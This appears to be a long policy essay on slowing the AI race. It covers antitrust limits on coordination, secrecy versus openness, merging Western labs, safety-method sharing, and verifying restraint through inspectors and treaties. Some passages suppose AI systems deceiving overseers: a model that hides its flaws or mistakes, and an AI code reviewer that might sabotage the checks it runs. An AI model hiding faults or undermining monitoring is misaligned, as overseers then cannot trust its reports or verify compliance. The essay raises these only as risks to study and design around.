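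Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four in a federal court in California, on behalf of paying customers nationwide. They argued that the companies had agreed to progress more slowly than competition would have made them, and that subscriptions would be worth less as a result. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint also cites the July statement as an early sign of coordination. The subscribers don't object to any company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

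The July statement is weak evidence, since American law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The exchange of 12 September helps the subscribers more, because competitors can form an illegal agreement without signing anything, and one chief executive had publicly invited the others to slow down. But calling a proposal good is not the same as promising to carry it out, and the subscribers would also have to show that any agreement harmed them.

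Altman and Amodei may both have been right about the law, because they meant different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably compare test methods or write safety standards without an exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. But an agreement to limit how fast each company improves its models is much closer to the output restriction that Felstead describes.

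Most of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and objected to asking antitrust officials to weigh lost competition against safety, since they have no expertise in safety. A third thought the major developers had already shown that they don't put safety first, and preferred direct regulation.

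The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are updating their guidance on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead proposed that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help with joint testing, but a letter from the Justice Department doesn't bind a state attorney general or a subscriber.

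An antitrust exemption looks less likely. Senators tried to add a narrow one to the annual defense bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as broad, and the administration's phrase implies that they wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

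Critics outside government made similar points. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The leading company gains the most from a limit that freezes everyone's position. The limit could still be a good idea, but this is a reason for someone other than the leader to set it.

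### A lead over China, and who gets to spend it

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes guarding American secrets from China and using the resulting lead for safety, rather than relying on agreements among companies. He sees the weak security at American laboratories as a problem of the commons. A company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for better security may fall behind domestic rivals, even though the country would be better off if every American company accepted it.

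Aschenbrenner thinks the secrets can be protected, and cites quantitative trading firms as evidence. An employee of such a firm could reveal enough in an hour's conversation to wipe out its advantage, yet these firms keep their edge. Their task is easier, though, because they sell no product that shows rivals what is possible. Aschenbrenner doubts that AI companies could keep out a determined foreign state without government help.

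The same commons problem affects how companies use a lead. A company that uses its lead to run safety tests falls behind its domestic rivals, and antitrust law makes it hard for companies to agree that they will all use their leads this way.

If the estimates of 90 days are right, the American lead over China is much smaller than the one or two years Aschenbrenner wanted. He could reply that poor security is the reason. Chinese companies might also have caught up through their own research, which American secrecy would not have prevented.

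A government that wanted a bigger lead might tell American companies to share their methods with each other. Suppose there are four American companies and one foreign rival. Company A has a method that triples the value of its computing power, and Company B has one that doubles it. The methods can be combined, so a company with both gets a sixfold gain.

| Developer | Computing power | Effective compute with its own methods | Effective compute after Americans pool their methods |
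|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Company B | 80 | 160 | 480 |
| Company C | 60 | 60 | 360 |
| Company D | 50 | 50 | 300 |
| Foreign rival | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Suppose a company keeps racing only while it has at least half the leader's effective compute. Then pooling the companies' methods increases the number in the race from two, A and B, to all four.

If everyone's effective compute doubles every three months, as it has on average at the frontier, these ratios imply that pooling increases A's lead over the foreign rival from about ten months to thirteen, but shrinks its lead over B from almost three months to one. A could then no longer spend two months on extra tests without losing first place, though an official who measured only the gap with the foreign rival would call the pooling a success.

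Pooling also makes leaks more likely. If each company has a 90 percent chance of keeping A's method secret for a year, the chance that nobody leaks it falls from 90 percent to 66 percent once all four have it. If the foreign rival obtained both methods, A's lead over it would shrink to about five months.

The result depends on how different the companies' methods are. If A and B had already discovered the same things, pooling would help only C and D. The result also depends on the half-the-leader rule. A rich company might keep racing from much further behind, in which case pooling would add no new racers but would still make the race closer.

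### Whether better security feeds the race

Keeping foreign spies out could intensify the race even if the American companies shared nothing. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model as soon as its developer had trained it, nobody would make money from training one, so few would invest. If theft were impossible, the first to build very powerful AI could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be huge. The real world is somewhere in between, and each improvement in security moves it towards the second extreme.

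For example, suppose finishing first is worth 100 if nobody steals the result and 25 if somebody does. Each company that enters the race spends 20, and all have the same chance of winning. With an 80 percent risk of theft, the expected prize is 40, which is enough to support two companies. If better security cuts the risk to 20 percent, the expected prize rises to 85, which is enough to support four.

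The post itself raises a serious problem for this argument. Security at AI companies was poor in 2025, yet investors were putting $40 billion into OpenAI. One likely explanation is that theft reduces the winner's prize much less than the argument assumes. A thief needs chips and skilled staff to exploit a stolen model, and the original developer keeps its customers and head start. If the prize is still worth 90 after a theft, the expected prize is 92 with weak security and 98 with strong security, so four companies would enter in either case.

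Security would then do little to intensify the race today, though its effect could grow if stealing a single file became enough to match a rival. The post doesn't consider misuse, but it concedes that people who worry mainly about misuse have a much stronger reason to want good security, since a terrorist group with a stolen model is dangerous however many companies are racing.

### Building powerful AI in secret

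Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, once thought that openness would make the race worse by leading rivals to speed up. In the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argues instead that rivals seem likely to race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces. China will probably find out through spying anyway, so secrecy mainly keeps the American public uninformed. Kokotajlo notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union.

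Kokotajlo expects that the first company to build AI that can do any mental task as well as the best people will hide it for months while using it to build something stronger. Its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. They would probably tell the White House, so that officials would see any whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

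This could go wrong in two ways. The small group might wrongly conclude that its AI was trustworthy, since so few people would struggle to catch a system that hides its flaws. Or the AI might work exactly as they wanted, which would give them more power than any group has ever had. Kokotajlo used to think the answer was for good people to develop such an AI first, but now believes that even they would be tempted to abuse that power.

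The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects employees who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But a company can take enormous risks without breaking any law, and the Act doesn't protect an employee who tells a newspaper about those risks.

Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish a lot while keeping the model weights secure. They would report how well their best internal systems score and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to any model still in use inside the company. They would also publish why they believe the model is safe, and let employees criticize those reasons in public without asking permission. Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for danger.

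Most of what Kokotajlo wants to reveal is about what the systems can do and whether they are safe. Competitors would learn how far ahead a company was, but not necessarily how it got there. The plan therefore depends heavily on the claim that competitors are already racing as hard as they can. OpenAI's quick response to the Navier–Stokes rumor is some evidence against that claim, though the company may only have moved computing power from other work.

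Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both want to keep the weights from spies and terrorists, so they disagree less about security than they seem to. Aschenbrenner would also keep research staff in shielded rooms and strictly separate their projects, and it is hard to see how thousands of outside researchers could study the models under those conditions. This security would prevent a lot of outside checking for little benefit if Aschenbrenner is wrong about the value of a lead. Kokotajlo may instead be wrong about competitors, in which case each published score gives them another reason to hurry.

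### Merging the Western projects

Merging American companies into a single project would be one way to stop them from racing each other. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, but the improvement might be modest, because teams inside the project could still compete and governments could regulate separate companies instead. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals. The European Union's top antitrust official has made a related argument, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

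The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A merged project could combine everyone's chips and methods, which might give it enough of a lead to slow down later. In the example above, the four American companies together have 290 units of computing power. Using both methods would raise their effective compute to 1,740, putting them about 18 months ahead of the foreign rival. That is better than pooling, which gave A a 13-month lead but put three competitors right behind it.

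But China might respond by merging its own companies. If that gave the foreign rival 100 units of computing power and a threefold method, the lead would be less than eight months, which is shorter than before the American companies merged. Hadshar and Davidson mention other ways the lead could shrink. A single project might be bureaucratic and less inventive, China might try harder to steal from it, or China might blockade Taiwan to cut off its chip supply.

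A merged project also might not use its lead to slow down. If politicians had created it to beat China, they might find it hard to justify a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the likely argument against one in September 2026. "We can't pause," he said, because the Chinese wouldn't.

Hadshar and Davidson are very unsure, but their best guess is that merging AI companies into one project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power. No competitor would have the expertise or the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would be closely tied to the government. It could have checks and balances, but its leaders might ignore them once it was powerful enough. Separate companies have to compete to survive, which limits each of them more dependably.

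They suggest ways to keep one company from dominating without a merger. For example, a government could make the leader sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. At the pace assumed above, those models would be about ten months behind. The sales would spread power more widely but also help weaker companies stay in the race, so people who fear a dictatorship and people who fear acceleration could reasonably disagree about requiring them.

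### Letting everyone see the research

The most open proposal is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's recommendation for how the United States should handle AI that surpasses people. The United States and China would regulate the most advanced AI together. To make that possible, they would adopt what the plan calls total research transparency. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at the evaluation organization METR, explains that anyone could see nearly everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs. Anyone could also run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected.

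The blog's author supports the idea after leading METR's work on a report about the risks of AI systems escaping human control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part, but METR had to show in advance how each question related to the risk, so it couldn't ask a company to describe its whole training process. The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints.

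If everyone could see the research, outsiders could notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. Rules would be easier to enforce, because a company that broke the spirit of a vague rule would have to explain itself to researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise to notice and good reason to complain. It would also be harder to build an AI system that secretly served its developer.

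The author admits that this would have major drawbacks. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up their most valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. In the example of the four American companies, the foreign rival would get both methods, and A's lead over it would fall from ten months to about five. All four American companies would be in the race, just as they would after pooling their methods.

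Plan A is meant to prevent that race through joint regulation, so the order of events matters. If the two governments agreed on limits before opening the research, each could check that the other was complying. If they opened the research first and the talks on limits then failed, every developer in both countries would permanently have the best methods, with no rule against using them.

The METR author expects a more limited system in which independent auditors see more than the public does. Companies could then keep their methods secret from each other while still letting auditors check how they use them. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

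## What rivals must share for restraint to hold

A company that tells its competitors nothing keeps its safety methods from them and gives them no way to check that it is showing restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop racing only if they can see each other stop. Even nuclear rivals, who hid almost everything from each other, chose to share a few things.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

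In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links (PALs), locks that stop anyone from detonating a weapon without the right code. Americans would be safer if Soviet weapons had them too, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that neither government wanted. The United States therefore shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Some of this sharing was public, as when John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference in December 1962.

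In the 1990s, however, the United States turned down China's request for help with similar locks. After 2001 it gave Pakistan helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material, but not PALs. American lawyers thought sharing them would be illegal, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared such cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and found that much depended on how complicated the technology was. The first PALs were simple enough that a general description was useful by itself. Later versions were built deep into the warhead, so explaining them properly could reveal how the warhead worked. Sharing something that complicated takes long contact between experts who trust each other, and American and Chinese weapons scientists had little such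 contact. They began meeting in the mid-1990s but stopped within a few years amid accusations of Chinese spying.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this history to AI. The United States may again want, for its own sake, to keep a competitor safer, but helping with safety could also help China build more capable systems. RAND considers it safer to avoid technical matters and discuss how each side manages risk and reports incidents.

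PALs were unusually easy to share because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful or help anyone build one sooner. The United States could share the idea of the lock and keep everything else secret. Few AI safety methods are so separate from the system they protect.

### Safety methods that make models more capable

In 2023 many people in the field thought it was easy to separate safety research from performance research. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), a report on a workshop that OpenAI organized with the University of California, Berkeley, described them as "two different research streams", so rivals could cooperate on safety while limiting access to research that improves performance. Its example was a model that knows nuclear physics (a capability) but refuses to explain how to build a bomb (a safety measure).

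The example works because a refusal adds nothing to what the model knows. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to classify because it makes models more useful as well as safer. Bucknall and colleagues call such gains in usefulness capability externalities.

Bucknall and colleagues list several ways in which cooperation between rival countries could go wrong:

- Joint safety research could make AI everywhere more capable.
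- It could help the weaker country catch up.
- It could expose secrets. For example, tests of whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons involve sensitive information about those weapons.
- One side could hide a backdoor in software that both sides use.

An official guarding a national lead would worry most about a rival catching up. Someone worried about acceleration has more reason to fear a general advance, even if both countries gain equally. Bucknall and colleagues note that this risk can be an argument against doing the research at all, even without a partner.

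They conclude that shared protocols and ways of verifying what AI developers are doing may suit cooperation especially well. A developer could follow a protocol for reporting accidents, for example, without learning how anyone else trains models. Their conclusion is close to RAND's advice, although RAND is more wary of technical work.

American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. Since 2017, American safety researchers' foreign co-authors have most often been based in China, though most American safety papers have no foreign authors. The two governments have cooperated much less. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

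### When developers spend safety on speed

Even a safety method that adds no capability can lead to more powerful AI sooner, just as better brakes lead some drivers to speed up. Robert Trager and colleagues have studied this problem, treating developers as trading safety against performance. In their work, a new safety insight lowers the risk if developers keep performance roughly where it was, but can raise it if they use the insight to push performance further.

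An example with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Suppose a company can train its next model carefully, with a 4 percent chance of disaster, or fast, with a 12 percent chance. The company would lose 100 in a disaster and gain 5 from speed. Going fast adds 8 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 8, which is more than the gain of 5, so the company trains carefully.

Now a rival shares a lock that stops thieves from running stolen models. Theft accounted for 2 points of the risk at either speed, so the chance of disaster falls from 4 to 2 percent for careful training and from 12 to 10 percent for fast training. Going fast still adds 8 points, so the company stays careful, and sharing has halved its risk.

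Suppose the rival instead shares a way of catching dangerous behavior during training, which halves the risk at both speeds. Careful training now carries a 2 percent risk and fast training 6 percent. Going fast adds only 4 points of risk, which is less than speed is worth to the company, so it speeds up. The method works as promised, but sharing it raises the company's risk from 4 percent to 6 percent.

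A much better method would lower the risk anyway. If it removed three-quarters of the danger at each speed, the company would train fast with a 3 percent risk. With these numbers, a method does harm only if it leaves between a third and five-eighths of the original risk. But someone worried about acceleration might object even to the 3 percent risk, because training fast leaves less time to find dangers that nobody has measured.

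The locks on nuclear weapons, known as permissive action links, may have had a similar effect. Members of Congress had worried about American weapons on allied aircraft, and the locks made it easier to keep those weapons in Europe.

Outsiders rarely see the plans a company would have followed without a new method, so it is hard to know how AI developers would respond to one. The example suggests that the safest methods to share are those that reduce dangers present at any speed, such as locks, incident reports and defenses against theft. Methods that make large training runs less frightening are more likely to encourage such runs. A binding limit on speed would remove the difficulty, because if the company had to train carefully, halving the risk would always bring it down to 2 percent. Its rivals would then want proof that it was obeying the limit.

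### Proving restraint without exposing secrets

States have long had this problem with weapons. Countries keep paying for arms races when both sides would be better off agreeing to stop, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. A country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries usually refuse because those inspectors would also learn things that would help the rival win a war.

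An agreement therefore has to be transparent enough to deter cheating and secure enough that the inspecting side wouldn't rather break it and exploit what it has learned. In their model, a state that cheats pays a cost *k* and has a probability λ of finishing a new weapon in each period. Finishing it would leave the state better off by *G* than if the agreement had simply collapsed. The most that the other side can offer for good behavior is *S*, the amount both sides save by avoiding an arms race. The cheater loses this reward if it finishes the weapon, which everyone then sees, or if monitors detect the work first, which they do with probability τ. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state will comply if

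[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Suppose λ is 10 percent, *k* is 1, *S* is 10 and *G* is 80. Monitors then have to detect cheating at least 67 percent of the time. If spies and satellites can do that, the two sides can agree without inspections. Otherwise, inspectors have to make up the difference. If inspections good enough to catch even half of all cheating would expose too many other secrets, no agreement is acceptable to both sides.

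Coe and Vaynman found this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, for example, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Warships took years to build in open dockyards, where spies could count them. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made passenger planes could switch to bombers. Checking would have required inspectors. Britain refused them partly to hide how few supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

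Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, blocked some weapons inspections in the 1990s even though little was left to find. The inspectors wanted to see his palaces and the security office that had hidden the weapons programs. That office also protected him, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he still had weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

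The United States and the Soviet Union got around the problem in 1987, when they banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators had first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

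### What inspectors would learn inside an AI company

Limits on large training runs resemble the warship treaties. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of factories. An inspector could learn how many chips a company had and how heavily it was using them without reading its code. A limit on training methods is more like a limit on bombers, because permitted work uses much of the same code and equipment.

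*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 would let people keep up to 16 such chips outside monitored buildings, so someone could discover many useful methods without breaking the limit. Proving that these methods work in a large model is harder, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and large experiments are easier to detect.

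To check what a company's researchers are doing, inspectors would have to look at code, experiment records and plans, which also contain the company's best methods. Suppose two companies agree not to use a dangerous training technique, and each sends an inspector to confirm that the other isn't using it. Each inspector has to read the other company's training code and learns permitted ways to build a better model from it, so the agreement ends up accelerating AI.

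The inspectors could come from a neutral organization that reports only whether each company is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could solve the problem in principle, but both sides have to believe that the organization is impartial and that nobody has infiltrated it. The Iraqi case shows why they might not. An inspector who later joins a competitor could also bring the methods along without meaning to.

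Scher suggests an AI reviewer that reads all of a company's code and reports only violations, like the sensor at the missile factory. Inspectors would still have to make sure the company showed it everything and nobody could trick it into approving banned work. The reviewer might also try to sabotage the checks. Scher acknowledges that some of the proposed methods are not yet ready for use.

Better monitoring technology will not necessarily help restraint hold. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), tools that make it easier to check an agreement can also make it easier to gather military secrets, so states may resist them. An AI system that could check ten million lines of code in an hour could also summarize the best ideas in them.

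AI may also be harder to control than missiles because the prize for cheating could be larger. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, some arms agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. A country that expected the winner of an AI race to dominate permanently might see no reason to accept equality. In the numerical example above, increasing *G* from 80 to 100 raises the share of cheating that monitors must catch from 67 to 89 percent, which would probably require much more intrusive inspections.

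On the other hand, secrets matter less while an agreement holds. If nobody may train a larger model, a rival that learns a better way to train one can't legally use the knowledge. But the limits could fail after rivals have learned each other's methods, which is also the danger with the open research in Plan A. Rivals can therefore be more open under an agreement they both expect to last than under one they expect to fail.

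### Sharing among government institutes

Governments could do some of this checking through the institutes that several have set up to test AI models. Leading developers already let the British and American institutes examine their models, sometimes before release. In November 2024 the institutes of ten governments, not including China's, held the first meeting of an international network and agreed to share findings "as appropriate".

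*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the British and American institutes could decide what is appropriate to share by asking whether the information might belong to a company, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or harm national security.

| Decision | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share with the whole network | Standards for testing models and managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident; lessons about running an institute |
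| Decide case by case | Early safety research; detailed test methods; forecasts of capabilities; test results, once the model is public |
| Keep from the network for now, though perhaps tell a trusted ally | Test results and access before release; detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies; model weights and training secrets |

Thurnherr is mainly concerned with leaks to hostile states, criminals and commercial competitors, but several of the reasons also apply to acceleration. Test results can point a competitor towards research it hadn't thought promising. Detailed test methods often include ways to draw out a model's full abilities, and research that makes a model safer can also make it more reliable. Someone wanting to slow every developer might therefore move test results into the bottom row even after release.

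That would make it harder for the institutes to support restraint. A government deciding whether to hold back its own companies wants to know how capable foreign models are before they come out, and Thurnherr would keep that information from the network. The information Thurnherr would share freely can help governments agree on how to measure a limit, but it wouldn't show whether anyone was respecting that limit. Thurnherr is cautious because the institutes depended largely on companies' goodwill in early 2025, and a company whose secrets leaked could stop cooperating.

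Partners also have to consider who else will see what they send. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had asked officials at the American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report to it informally. The center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. A foreign institute that warned American testers might also inform officials who want American companies to move faster.

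### What outside evaluators may publish

Private evaluators could do the checking instead. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI invited outside experts to work inside their companies. Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Within a week, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for such evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

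In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working in their offices would carry information to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from working inside two laboratories at once.

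The companies' positions then shifted. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may say so when the cuts are large.

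A notice that something is missing gives readers only limited help. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model has learned to hide its mistakes because of an unusual training step, which is a trade secret. If the company redacts the step, the public learns that the model is deceptive but can't judge whether the company has fixed the problem, and other developers may make the same mistake. If the evaluator publishes it, competitors learn a technique that may have made the model much stronger. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that such overlaps between trade secrets and safety findings lead to arguments and redactions.

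The evaluator could send the full explanation to a government institute and publish only the conclusion, which may be enough for checking restraint. Competitors get no technical help from a statement like "The company trained no model above the agreed limit this year," so a company that objects to publishing it is not protecting its methods. It would be reasonable to let companies remove technical details but not conclusions about whether they kept their promises.

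Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would protect secrets but somewhat weaken this kind of checking. A team that visited both companies in the same month could compare them using the same standards and tell each that the other was complying. With separate teams, each company would have to trust evaluators it doesn't know to judge its rival. A waiting period before an evaluator could join a competitor's staff would address the fear of leaks more directly.

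The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is Accenture's AI arm. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed setting up a standards body for the industry, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. That could make evaluations easier to compare, but a body controlled by the three companies would have the same independence problem.

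### Banning the research for everyone

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would stop dangerous research in every country, so that developers would no longer have to fear a rival's next discovery. It would forbid research that brings AI closer to surpassing people at every mental task, or that makes the treaty harder to enforce, such as ways to train a large model on chips scattered across many places. The treaty would also limit training runs to 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring only for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. People could go on using existing AI systems.

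An executive council would govern the treaty. The United States and China would be its first members, and each could gather its own intelligence on the other. A technical body would run the inspections. Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips, then sanctions and visa bans, and if necessary the members would disrupt their AI projects. Scher and colleagues think this global reach is essential because a halt by the United States and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before the next country caught up.

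Scher lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as does the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. They could also station auditors inside AI companies, like the federal inspectors who have worked full-time at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Other methods include interviewing researchers, reviewing papers before publication, monitoring work computers, searching offices with an international warrant, and running sting operations.

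The number of people to watch may be manageable. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the most capable AI. If the research were banned, Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would avoid an illegal field. Scher calls this figure speculative. Even 1 percent could matter if a government with good security backed it.

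AI systems that can do research themselves could make the treaty much harder to enforce. Anyone can copy a model, and small ones run on ordinary computers, so inspectors would find them harder to track than people. One advantage, according to Scher, is that watching AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people. But this helps only with systems that inspectors know about, and governments can't recall a capable model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

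Politics is a more immediate obstacle. Scher and colleagues concede that the will to sign such an agreement doesn't exist yet. Olson (2026) argued in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people in the United States trust either the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from it. Scher and colleagues also accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections, but they consider racing more dangerous than any of these. Their argument depends heavily on their view that AI smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. Someone who thought the risk was one in a thousand could reasonably reject the agreement.

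Critics can also object that the treaty would punish people for thinking and writing. Governments have banned dangerous experiments before, but much AI research consists of mathematics and short computer programs. Under the draft, a professor could go to prison for teaching an algorithm. Americans could challenge such a ban under the First Amendment, which a treaty can't override. Some of the checks would be oppressive even if legal. Scher lists polygraph tests among the 28 methods but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable, and that some of the methods might prove undesirable on closer study.

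Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the current path creates more. They want to restrict only research that leads towards the most dangerous AI or undermines enforcement. A narrow rule is fairer to researchers, but it has to describe what it forbids. Anyone planning to cheat could use a precise public list of banned methods as a starting point, but if the list were vague, honest researchers wouldn't know which experiments might put them in prison.
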